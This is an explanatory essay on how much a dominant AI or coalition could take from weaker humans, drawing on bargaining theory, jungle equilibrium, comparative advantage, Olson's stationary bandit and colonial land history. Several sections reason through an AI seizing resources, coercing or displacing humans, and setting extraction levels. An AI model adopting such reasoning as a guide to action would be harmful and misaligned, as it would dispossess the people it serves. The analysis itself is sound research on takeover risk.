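# How much a dominant AI agent or coalition would take from weaker agents and humans, and what limits it

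## What extraction is and what would happen without limits

Strong parties have often lived off weaker ones. Feudal lords took labour and rent from serfs, conquerors took tribute, and rulers taxed subjects who had no say in the matter. Some stopped well short of taking everything, and a good part of economics, history and game theory deals with why. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. An artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, might be a dominant agent, as might several AIs acting together or a few people in command of them. A dominant agent is an agent, or a coalition acting as one, that can impose terms the weaker party cannot overturn by itself. The weaker party may be a person, a whole population or a less capable AI.

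How much a dominant agent can take depends on what there is to seize and what the weaker party can keep out of reach. How much it would choose to take also depends on what it wants, how far ahead it looks and what it would use up or lose by taking. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) objects that people usually argue from a misaligned AI's great power and alien goals directly to catastrophe, without considering its incentives.

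### Extraction and its neighbours

Suppose a weaker party produces 100 units a year working on a dominant agent's land and needs 20 to survive. If it left, it would have 40, and the land would yield the dominant agent nothing. The 40 is the weaker party's outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves or refuses to deal. The two have 100 together and 40 apart, so their surplus, what they produce together beyond what they would have apart, is 60.

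John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) applies this to the sale of a phone. The seller will not go below $100 and the buyer will not go above $200. If each extra dollar matters equally to both, the product is largest at a price of $150, where each gains $50. If the dominant agent and the weaker party bargained as equals over the 60 units, the same rule would give the dominant agent 30 and leave the weaker party with 70.

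Extraction is the value one party takes from another beyond what the other would have agreed to give up if the two had been equally strong. In the example, extraction is whatever the dominant agent takes above 30.

That benchmark has two problems. First, Nash's rule takes the outside options as given, even if one party has worsened the other's. Suppose the weaker party could have had 80 elsewhere, but the dominant agent fenced off the good land and cut that to 40. Without the fence, the surplus would have been only 20, and equals would have agreed on a payment of 10. So 30 is the right payment only if the dominant agent did not itself make leaving so unattractive. Second, the rule fits emergencies poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker lost in the desert who values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gets 99.9% of the surplus, far more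 than an equal split would give her, yet hardly anyone would say she took advantage of the seller. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer preferred to ask what price a competitive market would set if neither side were under special pressure. This handles the hiker much better, because with several sellers to choose from she would pay very little. The equal split is still useful where there is no such market, provided one checks how the outside options came about.

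Trade on terms that equals would accept involves no extraction, and hard bargaining usually doesn't either. If one of two equals holds out and gets 35 units when the other had hoped to pay 30, the other could have held out too. Bargaining can become extraction when one side has no comparable way to push back. For example, an employer might gain $10 an hour from a worker who needs $2 an hour to subsist and has no other options. The employer can pay $3 and keep $7 of the $8 surplus. The worker is better off with the job than without it, but still gives up more than an equal would.

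For this reason, extraction covers more than some older tests of exploitation do. In the economist John Roemer's account of feudal exploitation, a dominant group exploits another if the other group would do better by withdrawing with its own possessions and the dominant group would then do worse. In the example, only takings above 60 meet this test, because only then would the weaker party do better by leaving. Between 30 and 60, the weaker party is better off staying, but the dominant agent is still extracting.

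Fraud works through false beliefs, so a swindler may be weaker than the victim. It becomes a means of extraction when the deception succeeds because one side is more capable, as could happen between an ASI and a human.

Displacement differs from all of these because the strong party ruins someone it has no use for. In *Foundations of Class Analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1999) says that exploiters depend on the effort of the people they exploit, whereas in what he calls nonexploitative economic oppression, the privileged group gains from shutting others out and does not need them. Being needed gives exploited people some power that excluded people lack, because the exploited control how hard they work and an exploiter has to pay for supervision and sanctions to get effort out of them.

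Thompson considers the same case for AI, in which a self-sufficient ASI has little reason to steal from humans but harms them as a side effect of its projects, much as a factory pollutes a river. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage if both sides could define and enforce the bargain cheaply. This seems the weakest part of his argument, because a self-sufficient ASI may want nothing that humans have. Any limit that depends on the value of what the weaker party produces protects against extraction but does little to prevent displacement.

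### How much the dominant agent can take

The dominant agent can seize all 100 units once, but the weaker party would then starve. To keep taking units every year, the dominant agent has to leave 20, so it can take at most 80. If the weaker party is also free to go elsewhere, where it could have 40, it will stay only if it keeps at least that much, so the dominant agent can take at most 60.

| Situation | Most the dominant agent can take | Left to the weaker party | Extraction (the part above 30) |
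|---|---|---|---|
| One seizure, no concern for next year | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| The weaker party must survive | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| It must survive and is free to leave | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| The two are equally strong | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Whether the bottom rows apply depends on the weaker party's security level, which is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the dominant agent does. That level is 40 if the weaker party can leave at any time. It drops to zero if the dominant agent can block the road, even though a better life still exists elsewhere. The weaker party needs 20 units to survive, but needing them doesn't guarantee that it will get them.

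The survival limit binds only an agent that cares enough about future income. Economists measure this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 80 a year forever, starting now, is worth 80/(1 − 0.9), or 800, far more than the 100 from a single ruinous seizure. With a factor of 0.1, the same income is worth only about 89, so the seizure is worth more. The two are worth the same at a factor of 0.2.

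Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, made the survival limit measurable. They imagined a society of 100 people in which 99 live at a subsistence level of 10 units each. If total income is 1,050, the remaining person can have at most 60, and if it is 2,000, that person can have 1,010. The most an elite can take therefore rises with output. They note that a ruler who took everything would soon be alone, because no one else could survive. When the elite is very small, the highest possible Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, is (α − 1)/α, where α is average income as a multiple of subsistence. In the running example α is 5, so the maximum is 0.8, which matches the 80 units out of 100.

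They then compared this ceiling with estimates for 28 societies, from the first-century Roman Empire to British-ruled India in 1947. Many were close to the ceiling, according to Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies* (2025), while Holland and England moved away from it as they developed. The estimates are rough, and most come from old tables of social classes and their average incomes. They also measure inequality, which can have causes other than seizure. Still, they suggest that bare survival was the limit that mattered for many elites, though not the only possible one. Milanovic and colleagues name rebellion and the cost of policing as reasons an elite might take less than the maximum.

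### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The weaker party in this example can only stay or leave. Several of the proposed limits assume that each side can also help or hurt the other, and that the two will meet again. Game theorists study such interactions with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

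In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A player's security level in this game is 1, since defecting always yields at least that.

When the game is repeated, a player can base its choice on what the other did before. In a strategy known as grim trigger, one player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If the other player's discount factor is δ, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) to that player. Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. But it breaks down if both players know which round is last. Both will defect in that round whatever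 has happened, so nothing done in the round before can affect it. They will therefore defect in the round before too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition can support patterns other than mutual cooperation, including some that keep two parties from ruining each other but give one of them a much larger share. If one player defects every fourth round and the other always cooperates, the first averages 3.5 points a round and the second 2.25. A patient second player will accept this if the penalty for refusing is permanent mutual defection, which would give them only 1 point a round.

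### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which only the stronger agent can take from the weaker, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where both players have the same power to do harm. The economy has a fixed stock of goods, and its agents are ranked by strength. Everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which no agent wants to take anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent.

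Such a division is simple to find. The strongest agent picks the bundle it likes best, the next strongest picks from what remains, and so on. If there are as many houses as agents and each agent can live in only one, they choose houses in order of strength. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an equilibrium always exists. Under standard smoothness assumptions, it is also unique and Pareto efficient, meaning no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

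An allocation can be efficient in this sense and still have much less total value than another. Suppose the stronger of two agents values house A at 10 and house B at 9, while the weaker values A at 50 and B at 5. The stronger takes A and the weaker gets B, for a total value of 15. Swapping houses would raise the total to 59. In a market the weaker agent would pay the stronger to swap, but in the jungle nobody enforces payment. Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) prove in *The Market and the Jungle* that when people do the same work in both systems, the market maximises total value but the jungle does not always do so.

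Weaker agents get anything only because there are limits on how much stronger agents can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without these limits, the strongest agent gets everything. In the running example, a dominant agent that can use only 50 units takes 50, and one that can always use more takes all 100. The model covers a single period, so the weaker party's starvation has no later consequences.

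In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans puts an AI at the top of this ranking. Humans in his model have strengths between 0 and 1 and hold various amounts of a resource, while the AI starts with none. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans also lets a strong agent seize from many weaker ones at once, a change to the original model that he takes from *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017). His first proposition is that the AI has everything in the only equilibrium if two conditions hold. The AI must be stronger than every other agent, and its utility, which measures how well it is doing by its own goal, must still be rising when it holds all the resources. The second condition is written π′(X) > 0, where X is the total amount of resources and π(x)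 is the AI's utility from x units.

Gans omits the proof as trivial. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so any disagreement has to be about those. They are that the AI loses nothing by using force, that it always wants more, that weaker agents cannot combine against it, and that seizing more does not reduce how much there is to take. Each limit on extraction comes from dropping one or more of these assumptions.

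Unlimited appetite is less far-fetched for a machine than for a person, who can eat only so much. A paperclip maker with today's methods would have no use for most materials, but Gans points out that it could invest in research until it could use nearly all of them. An AI whose appetite ran out sooner would leave some resources untaken. The ban on coalitions mainly keeps the model simple. Piccione and Rubinstein say they imposed it to match the standard model of a market, and Gans kept it. The ban matters for the strongest agents as well as the weakest, since Gans later argues that an AI would not switch on a helper stronger than itself.

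The least realistic assumption is that the stock of goods is fixed. People who expect to lose what they make will make less of it, make something else, or leave. Carbajal and colleagues build part of this into their jungle model, where people choose an occupation before they learn their place in the ranking, knowing that someone stronger may direct what they produce and consume. When individuals are identical, none of them does better in a jungle where all choose the same occupation than in a market.

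The assumption that force takes no resources is easier to defend than it may seem. Rubinstein argues in his closing comments to the 2007 paper that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weak give up their goods without a fight, so the strong spend nothing on fighting. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a later restatement of the model, also count rank, rhetoric and charm as forms of power, and a very persuasive AI might rely on these almost entirely. But an AI may first have to acquire its strength, so Gans also considers one that starts with no power and must spend resources to gain it. This AI takes from the weakest people first and uses what it takes to overpower the next. It still ends up with everything if each further person holds more than the AI must spend to overpower them. If beyond some point the AI would always have to spend more than it could take,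 it stops there, and the people above that point keep what they have.

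## When a stronger agent would trade instead of seizing

Nobody buys or sells anything in the jungle model, so a strong agent that wants something can only take it. Economists have an old reason to think it would often do better to trade. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. If the same holds between people and a far more capable AI, people would always have something to offer it.

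### The argument from comparative advantage

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online essay, gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Making a video uses as much energy as making four hamburgers for the AI, but only one for the person, so the person has a comparative advantage in videos. If the person trades a video to the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

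The AI has limited energy and computing power, so making more of one thing means making less of another. People face different trade-offs, so the two sides can produce more in total if each makes more of what it gives up least to make. Since either side can refuse to deal, any terms they agree on leave both better off than they would be alone. This holds however superior the AI is overall. If it gives up four hamburgers to make one video, it would still give up four after becoming a million times more efficient at making both.

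The economist Noah Smith uses this reasoning to conclude that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. He argues that something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AIs, so their owners will put them to the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, an essay replying to Smith, accepts the theory but objects that its simplifying assumptions have been safe only in the past.

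### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that the AI can't take what the person has. In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules on each video it buys, but the person uses 10,000 joules to make it, enough for the AI to make 500 videos. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that the AI would much rather have the energy than the trade. If the person could make 100 videos in a day and the world lasted only that day, the essay estimates that the AI would attempt a seizure even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure ignores the trade that a failed attempt would forfeit. Trading would save the AI 1,000 joules over the day and a successful seizure would bring it 1,000,000, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in 1,000, which is still a very low threshold.

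*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to an unstated premise in Ricardo's argument, that each side owns itself and can choose to be left alone. This premise matters because each side's outside options set the limits on how the output is divided. Suppose the dictator of England conquered Portugal and told everyone there what to produce. He would still want to assign the work by comparative advantage, because that gives the largest output, but how much of it the Portuguese kept would depend entirely on him.

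The horses in that title come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it needs to live. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that the theory never applied, since horses did not choose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. Both explanations seem right. Even a free horse would have starved if it had only its labour to sell and that labour earned less than the price of its hay. But a horse that securely owned a pasture could have lived on the grass, with any gains from trade as a bonus.

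The same two writers differ over the European settlement of America. Yudkowsky says that Ricardo's law gave Europeans no reason to leave Native Americans their land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land. The other replies that peaceful trade did make Europeans richer than no contact would have, but that taking the land could make them richer still, and that a conqueror sometimes takes both land and labour. The legal scholar Eric Kades draws a fitting contrast between the French and the British in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). The French in North America mainly wanted furs, and Native Americans were much better trappers than they were. The British wanted farmland, which meant clearing the forests where Native Americans hunted. Kades thinks this may be why the French had more peaceful relations with them.

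So for the dominant agent to gain by keeping people, they would have to produce more for it than it could get from the same resources without them, not just more than they consume. In the running example, the weaker party is worth at most 80 units a year to the dominant agent. If the dominant agent could get 90 from the same land without the weaker party, it would lose 10 units a year by keeping it. Yudkowsky applies this argument to sunlight. About one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light falls on Earth, and he compares asking a superintelligence to spare it with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would buy a cookie for $77 only if he wanted it that much and could not get one more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to turn Earth's sunlight into more of what the superintelligence values than it could make from that sunlight itself. Smith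 concedes that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this, but that political limit lasts only as long as governments can enforce it.

Trade also has to be worth the trouble of arranging. The essay answering Smith observes that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would need to explain it to a person, and would usually do it better. A reader replied that AIs would be so busy with valuable research that even inferior human work would be worth buying. That is a reason to buy work that needs little supervision, but explaining and checking a job also takes up the AI's valuable time. In the hamburger example, the AI can never save more than 15 joules on a video, since the person will not sell one for less than a hamburger. If ordering and checking the video takes more than that, the AI will make its own.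 As the AI becomes more efficient, the possible saving shrinks further, while the energy it spends dealing with a slow human may hardly fall.

In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. She is responding to the common argument that an AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and chasing away other insects, and that people could take almost none of it by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. But people can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise. An AI could talk to people, so the comparison fails in the most important respect.

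Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything that humans do. An AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with people. Her argument is good evidence that the weak can be useful to the strong despite a huge difference in power. It gives less reassurance that the strong won't seize what the weak own, because ants own almost nothing that people want. One of her examples is also closer to extraction than to ordinary trade. She says that people and ants would both gain if people could tell the ants to leave the house or die, but a colony as strong as the people would have no reason to accept that offer.

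Finally, unlike the countries in Ricardo's model, an AI might be able to build machines that replace what the weaker party produces, which would remove its reason to trade with that party.

### Raid or trade

When property is not secure, whether a party takes or trades depends on what it would lose by taking. Anderson and McChesney (1994) modelled this choice in *Raid or Trade?* for settlers and Native Americans with competing claims to land. In their model, each side compares a negotiated deal with what it expects from a fight. Fighting destroys lives and property, so if the two sides agree about who would win, both can do better by settling.

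Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to each of two groups. The weaker group holds it, and the stronger group has a 0.8 probability of winning a war for it. Whoever wins, the war would destroy 20 of the stronger group's wealth and 10 of the weaker group's. The stronger group can expect 60 from fighting (80 − 20), so it will pay up to 40 for the land. The weaker group can expect 10 (20 − 10), so it will accept anything above 10. The gap between the two prices is 30, the total wealth the war would destroy.

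*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) gives a formula for when two sides can both gain by trading instead of fighting. Each side's surplus from trade is its cost of fighting, minus its gain from fighting, minus its cost of trading. Trade can benefit both sides if their surpluses add up to more than zero. In the example, the stronger side's expected gain in land equals the weaker side's expected loss, so the two cancel out and trade can benefit both if fighting costs more in total than trading. War can still break out if the sides disagree about the odds. If the weaker side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it will hold out for 50, which is more than the stronger side will pay.

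The historical record broadly fits the model. Between 1790 and 1840, treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney argue that negotiating became harder while fighting became less of a burden on settlers. As The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarizes their argument about negotiation, Eastern tribes farmed land that their neighbours recognized as theirs, while Plains peoples followed the bison and had claims that were harder to define and therefore harder to buy. Meanwhile, a standing army relieved settlers of having to fight for themselves or rely on local militias. In a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild,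 Wild West*, Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers personally benefit from war even when the population as a whole loses.

The army grew while the frontier was moving onto the Plains, so the counts alone can't separate the two explanations. They also leave out force that involved no battle. The government expelled the Cherokee from the Southeast in the 1830s, when treaties still outnumbered battles. Candela and Geloso cite an estimate that the removal cost the government 3% of US GDP in 1830. The government went ahead anyway, perhaps because the people who wanted the land weren't paying for the removal.

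Candela and Geloso test this idea about who pays for war by studying the Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. The Acadians lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until the British deported most of them in 1755. Neither France nor Britain took much interest in governing the area, so the settlers would have had to pay for any war themselves. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and taxpayers across the empire paid for them. Quebec, New England and New York all had a much larger fur trade than Acadia, yet they had wars with their neighbours. Candela and Geloso infer that comparative advantage was not enough by itself to keep the peace. One small region can't prove the point, but the comparison suggests that a dominant coalition may be more likely to fight than trade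 if its leaders can make others pay for its wars. Leaders who could send machines to fight would also not need to find willing soldiers.

### Buying under threat

Kades agrees with Anderson and McChesney that the United States took little land by direct force, but he doesn't think it faced a sharp choice between raiding and trading. American officials combined buying with bluffs, fraud and threats to get land as cheaply as they could. They openly preferred buying for practical reasons. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying the land would cost less than fighting for it. He had good reason to think so, since a single war in 1676 had damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men.

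Kades illustrates the bargaining with a simple game in which peace is worth 10 units and each side can be tough or conciliatory. If both are conciliatory, they get 5 each. If only the United States is tough, it gets 9 and the Native Americans get 1. If only the Native Americans are tough, they get 7 and the United States gets 3. If both are tough, they fight, and the United States gets 2 and the Native Americans get nothing. Each side does best to give in to a tough opponent, so the result depends on which side can convince the other that it won't give in. If the United States succeeds, it gets 4 units more than in an even split, without fighting.

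The United States could also change the payoffs. The Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) that only the government could acquire Native American land, so sellers could not make buyers compete. Settlers spread disease and drove away game wherever they went, which left the tribes less able to defend their land and made it less valuable to them. Kades argues that American land laws steered settlement in ways that increased both effects. Carlos, Feir and Redish find in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that settlers' property rights grew stronger as the country increasingly disregarded those of Indigenous people.

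Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this kind of pressure. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous group chooses how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and if the group rejects it, there is war. The settlers use early violence to lower the price they pay later. They use more when violence is easier for them or resistance is harder for the group. When outside supporters make resistance easier, violence falls and the price rises. Wood (1992), in an empirical study of the treaties titled *The elasticity of force*, also concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid.

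### The paradox of power

A weaker party can sometimes make itself hard to rob. In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller sides in a conflict often gain on richer ones. His explanation was that the poorer side has an incentive to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

In the model, as Heley (2022) sets it out in a computer implementation, each side divides its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F. The productive efforts combine into a joint income, and the fighting efforts determine how the two sides divide it. Side 1's share is

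p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

where m measures how decisive fighting is. The formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock's work on contests for political favours, which Hirshleifer had discussed in an earlier paper. A side that fights twice as hard as the other gets two thirds of the income when m is 1 and about 94% when m is 4.

Suppose an AI has 150 units of resources, a human group has 50, and their joint income equals the total they put into production. Each side chooses the fighting effort that maximizes its own income, given the other's choice. The table shows the results, rounded to whole units.

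| Conditions | AI's fighting effort | Group's fighting effort | Joint income | AI's income | Group's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| m = 4 | 69 | 50 | 81 | 63 | 17 |
| m = 1, and the AI's effort counts 100 times over | 8 | 50 | 142 | 134 | 8 |

When m is 1, the group puts everything it has into fighting, the AI puts in a third of its resources, and they end up with equal incomes. The group gives up little by not producing, because most of what they are fighting over would come from the AI anyway. But the conflict uses up half of their combined resources. When m is 4, the group still puts everything into fighting, but the AI ends up with 3.7 times as much income. In this example, the income gap exceeds the initial 3 to 1 gap in resources once m passes about 3.4. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*,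 found support for the paradox in laboratory experiments.

The first two rows assume that a unit of fighting effort is equally effective for both sides. This is reasonable for two groups of people with similar weapons, but not for a dominant AI. The last row keeps m at 1 and counts each unit of the AI's fighting effort as 100 of the group's. The AI then spends only 8 units on fighting and gets about 94% of the joint income. So the paradox protects a poor side that fights about as well as its opponent, but does little for one whose opponent has much better weapons.

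### When force becomes cheap

In the land example, the stronger side would pay up to 40 for the land when war would cost it 20. If war would cost it only 5, it would pay at most 25. Suppose the weaker side believed it had a 40% chance of winning and refused to sell for less than 30. The two sides could agree on a sale at the higher cost of war, but at the lower cost they would fight. Lowering the stronger side's cost of war therefore reduces what it will pay to avoid one and makes a mistake about the odds more likely to lead to war.

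If the stronger side were certain to win a fight without losing anything, it would pay nothing for land, and it would hardly matter to the weaker side whether it gave up the land in a treaty or lost it in a raid. Open fighting could then be rare even while the strong took a great deal, so a long peace would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

Some things remain hard to take by force however good the weapons are. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that much of a country's value lies in its infrastructure, which an invader would have to rebuild, and its people, whom it would have to win over. An AI could compel people to work, but it would still have to supervise them, and Wright counts this need for supervision among the sources of exploited people's power. Land, energy and stored goods can be taken without anyone's cooperation, so a weaker party would lose them first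 as using force took fewer resources.

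## A ruler's interest in what its subjects produce

A raider can carry off grain already in the barn, but next year's grain will exist only if someone plants it. People who expect to lose the whole harvest have little reason to plant more than they can eat or hide. A dominant agent that plans to stay therefore has a reason to let its subjects keep something, even if it can use force without any loss to itself and they cannot leave.

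### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this reason in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He thought of it while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also fought bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because the bandits soon moved on, while Feng kept taxing them.

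Olson argued that a roving bandit takes all he can because he gets nothing from what his victims produce after he leaves. Where many such bandits pass through, people produce very little, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people make gives them a reason to work and save. His share of the larger output can easily exceed what he could have plundered. Olson called this stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest. He compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. He did not pursue another part of the comparison, which is that a rancher also slaughters cattle when they are worth more as meat.

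A ruler's share of national income determines how much he will spend on order, roads and other public goods. If he receives a third of any increase in income, he will keep spending until the last unit spent adds only three units to income. He would not spend a unit that added 2.5, even though his subjects would gain, because he would get back only 0.83. His subjects therefore get some public goods, but fewer than they would choose for themselves.

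This assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power long enough to collect. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 units and yields 10 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, a ruler who expects to last 20 years would collect 200 in tax, so he leaves the orchard alone. One who expects to last five years would collect only 50, so he gains by seizing it. A ruler with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why they might even welcome a dynasty. He added that an autocrat's promise not to confiscate is never fully credible, because no court can overrule him. People will therefore invest less, even under a ruler who means to keep his word.

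### How high a ruler would set the tax

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire modeled this mathematically in 1996, and McGuire restated and extended the model in *Failures in Governance* (2001). A ruling group earns a share F of the economy's market income and sets a single tax rate t for everyone. Taxes discourage work, so the economy produces only a fraction r(t) of its potential output. The group keeps its own earnings and takes a fraction t of everyone else's, so its share of actual output is F + (1 − F)t.

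Suppose potential output is 100 and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit, so that output is 100(1 − t). A ruler who earns nothing in the market collects 100t(1 − t), which is largest when t is one half. Output is then 50, and the ruler gets 25. A rate of 60% would bring in only 24. For a group that earns a share F of market income, the best rate is

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

as long as F is below one half. Above that, the best rate is zero.

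| Share of market income the rulers earn | Tax rate they choose | Total output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One quarter | 1/3 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| One half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Cutting the tax rate slightly below one half would hardly change what the rulers collect, but it would raise total output. A group with its own market earnings benefits from that extra output, so it chooses a lower rate than a ruler who lives entirely on taxes. Once the group earns half of all income, any tax would reduce its own earnings by more than it could take from the others. The table leaves out public goods, and even this group would need some tax to pay for them.

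In the running example, a dominant agent could take 80 of a trapped party's 100 units, because the weaker party kept producing 100 as long as it survived. If output shrinks with the tax, the dominant agent does best to take 25, which leaves the weaker party 25, slightly more than the 20 it needs. The weaker party is much better off than if it were left with 20, especially since it also works less. The tax is still very wasteful, because the weaker party has 75 units less than it would have without the tax and the dominant agent gains only a third of that.

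The protection also depends on how much output falls as the tax rises. If a full tax only halved output, so that output was 100(1 − t/2), the ruler would gain from every increase in the rate until people began to starve. It would stop at a rate of about 69%, taking 45 units and leaving 20.

A well-informed ruler could do even better by demanding a fixed amount instead of a percentage. If it demanded 80 units, people would keep everything they made above 80, so they would have every reason to produce the full 100. Few rulers have known enough about each subject to do this, since a demand that is slightly too high ruins people and one that is too low leaves them more than they need. Stalin came closer than most. Olson notes that Stalinist regimes took a larger share of output than any others had, using hidden taxes that treated different parts of people's income differently. An AI that could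 monitor everyone's work might set such demands accurately, leaving people with little protection besides the survival limit.

### Rulers who can tell their subjects apart

The encouraging results for rulers who earn market income depend on everyone paying the same tax rate. McGuire drops this assumption and considers a group that controls an "internal colony", a part of the population that it can tax separately. He finds that the group treats the colony exactly as a selfish autocrat would, setting the tax that raises the most revenue and spending on the colony's public goods only as long as it gets the money back in taxes.

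Suppose the rulers in the example who earn a quarter of market income can exempt themselves from the tax. They keep their own 25 units and tax everyone else at one half. The others' output falls from 75 to 37.5, of which the rulers take 18.75. The rulers end up with about 44 units instead of 33, and the others with about 19 instead of 33. With this exemption, even rulers who earned half the market income would tax everyone else. A coalition of AI owners, or an AI with businesses of its own, could presumably tell its own income from other people's, so a large stake in the economy would not be enough to make it lenient.

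Owning businesses can even make a ruling group harsher. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lecture 2*, lists three reasons for an elite to tax the middle class: to raise revenue, to manipulate the prices of labour and other inputs, and to consolidate its power. McGuire and Olson's model includes only the first. If middle-class employers compete with the elite for workers, taxing those employers out of business lowers the wages the elite has to pay. An AI that needed energy and chips might likewise gain by taxing human firms until they stopped competing for those inputs.

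A ruler could consolidate power this way while giving up little revenue. In the example, raising the tax from 50% to 55% reduces revenue by only a quarter of a unit, but leaves the subjects with about 20 units instead of 25. A ruler who feared a revolt might gladly accept that loss to leave them with less to fight with. A ruler could also help its subjects at the same small loss, since cutting the rate to 45% would reduce revenue by a quarter of a unit and leave them with about 30.

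Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises the more basic objection that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizing business, when real ones included Stalin and Mao. Mao ruled for decades, yet his policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of the people whose work his state depended on. A ruler who is secure and expects to stay in power has a reason to protect output, but he may not know how, or may care more about other aims.

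### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Olson's account of how governments began is hard to test, because the first reliable statistics came from governments that already existed. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested it in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas to militias, rebels with foreign ties and units of its own army that ran protection rackets. One militia controlled 108 villages in 2017. It took a census, collected a monthly tax from each adult, punished theft and charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it had set to compete with the official one.

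Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to 239 villages. They spent a week in each, working with local experts and households to reconstruct what had happened every year since 1995 in the villages and at 411 nearby mines. He then compared how armed groups responded to rises in the prices of coltan and gold. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in heavy bags. A gold miner finds a few grams a day at most and can hide or even swallow them.

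In 2000, speculation and demand for Sony's new PlayStation 2 drove the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Armed groups in Congo had little influence on either price, so if their behaviour changed when prices did, the prices were probably the cause.

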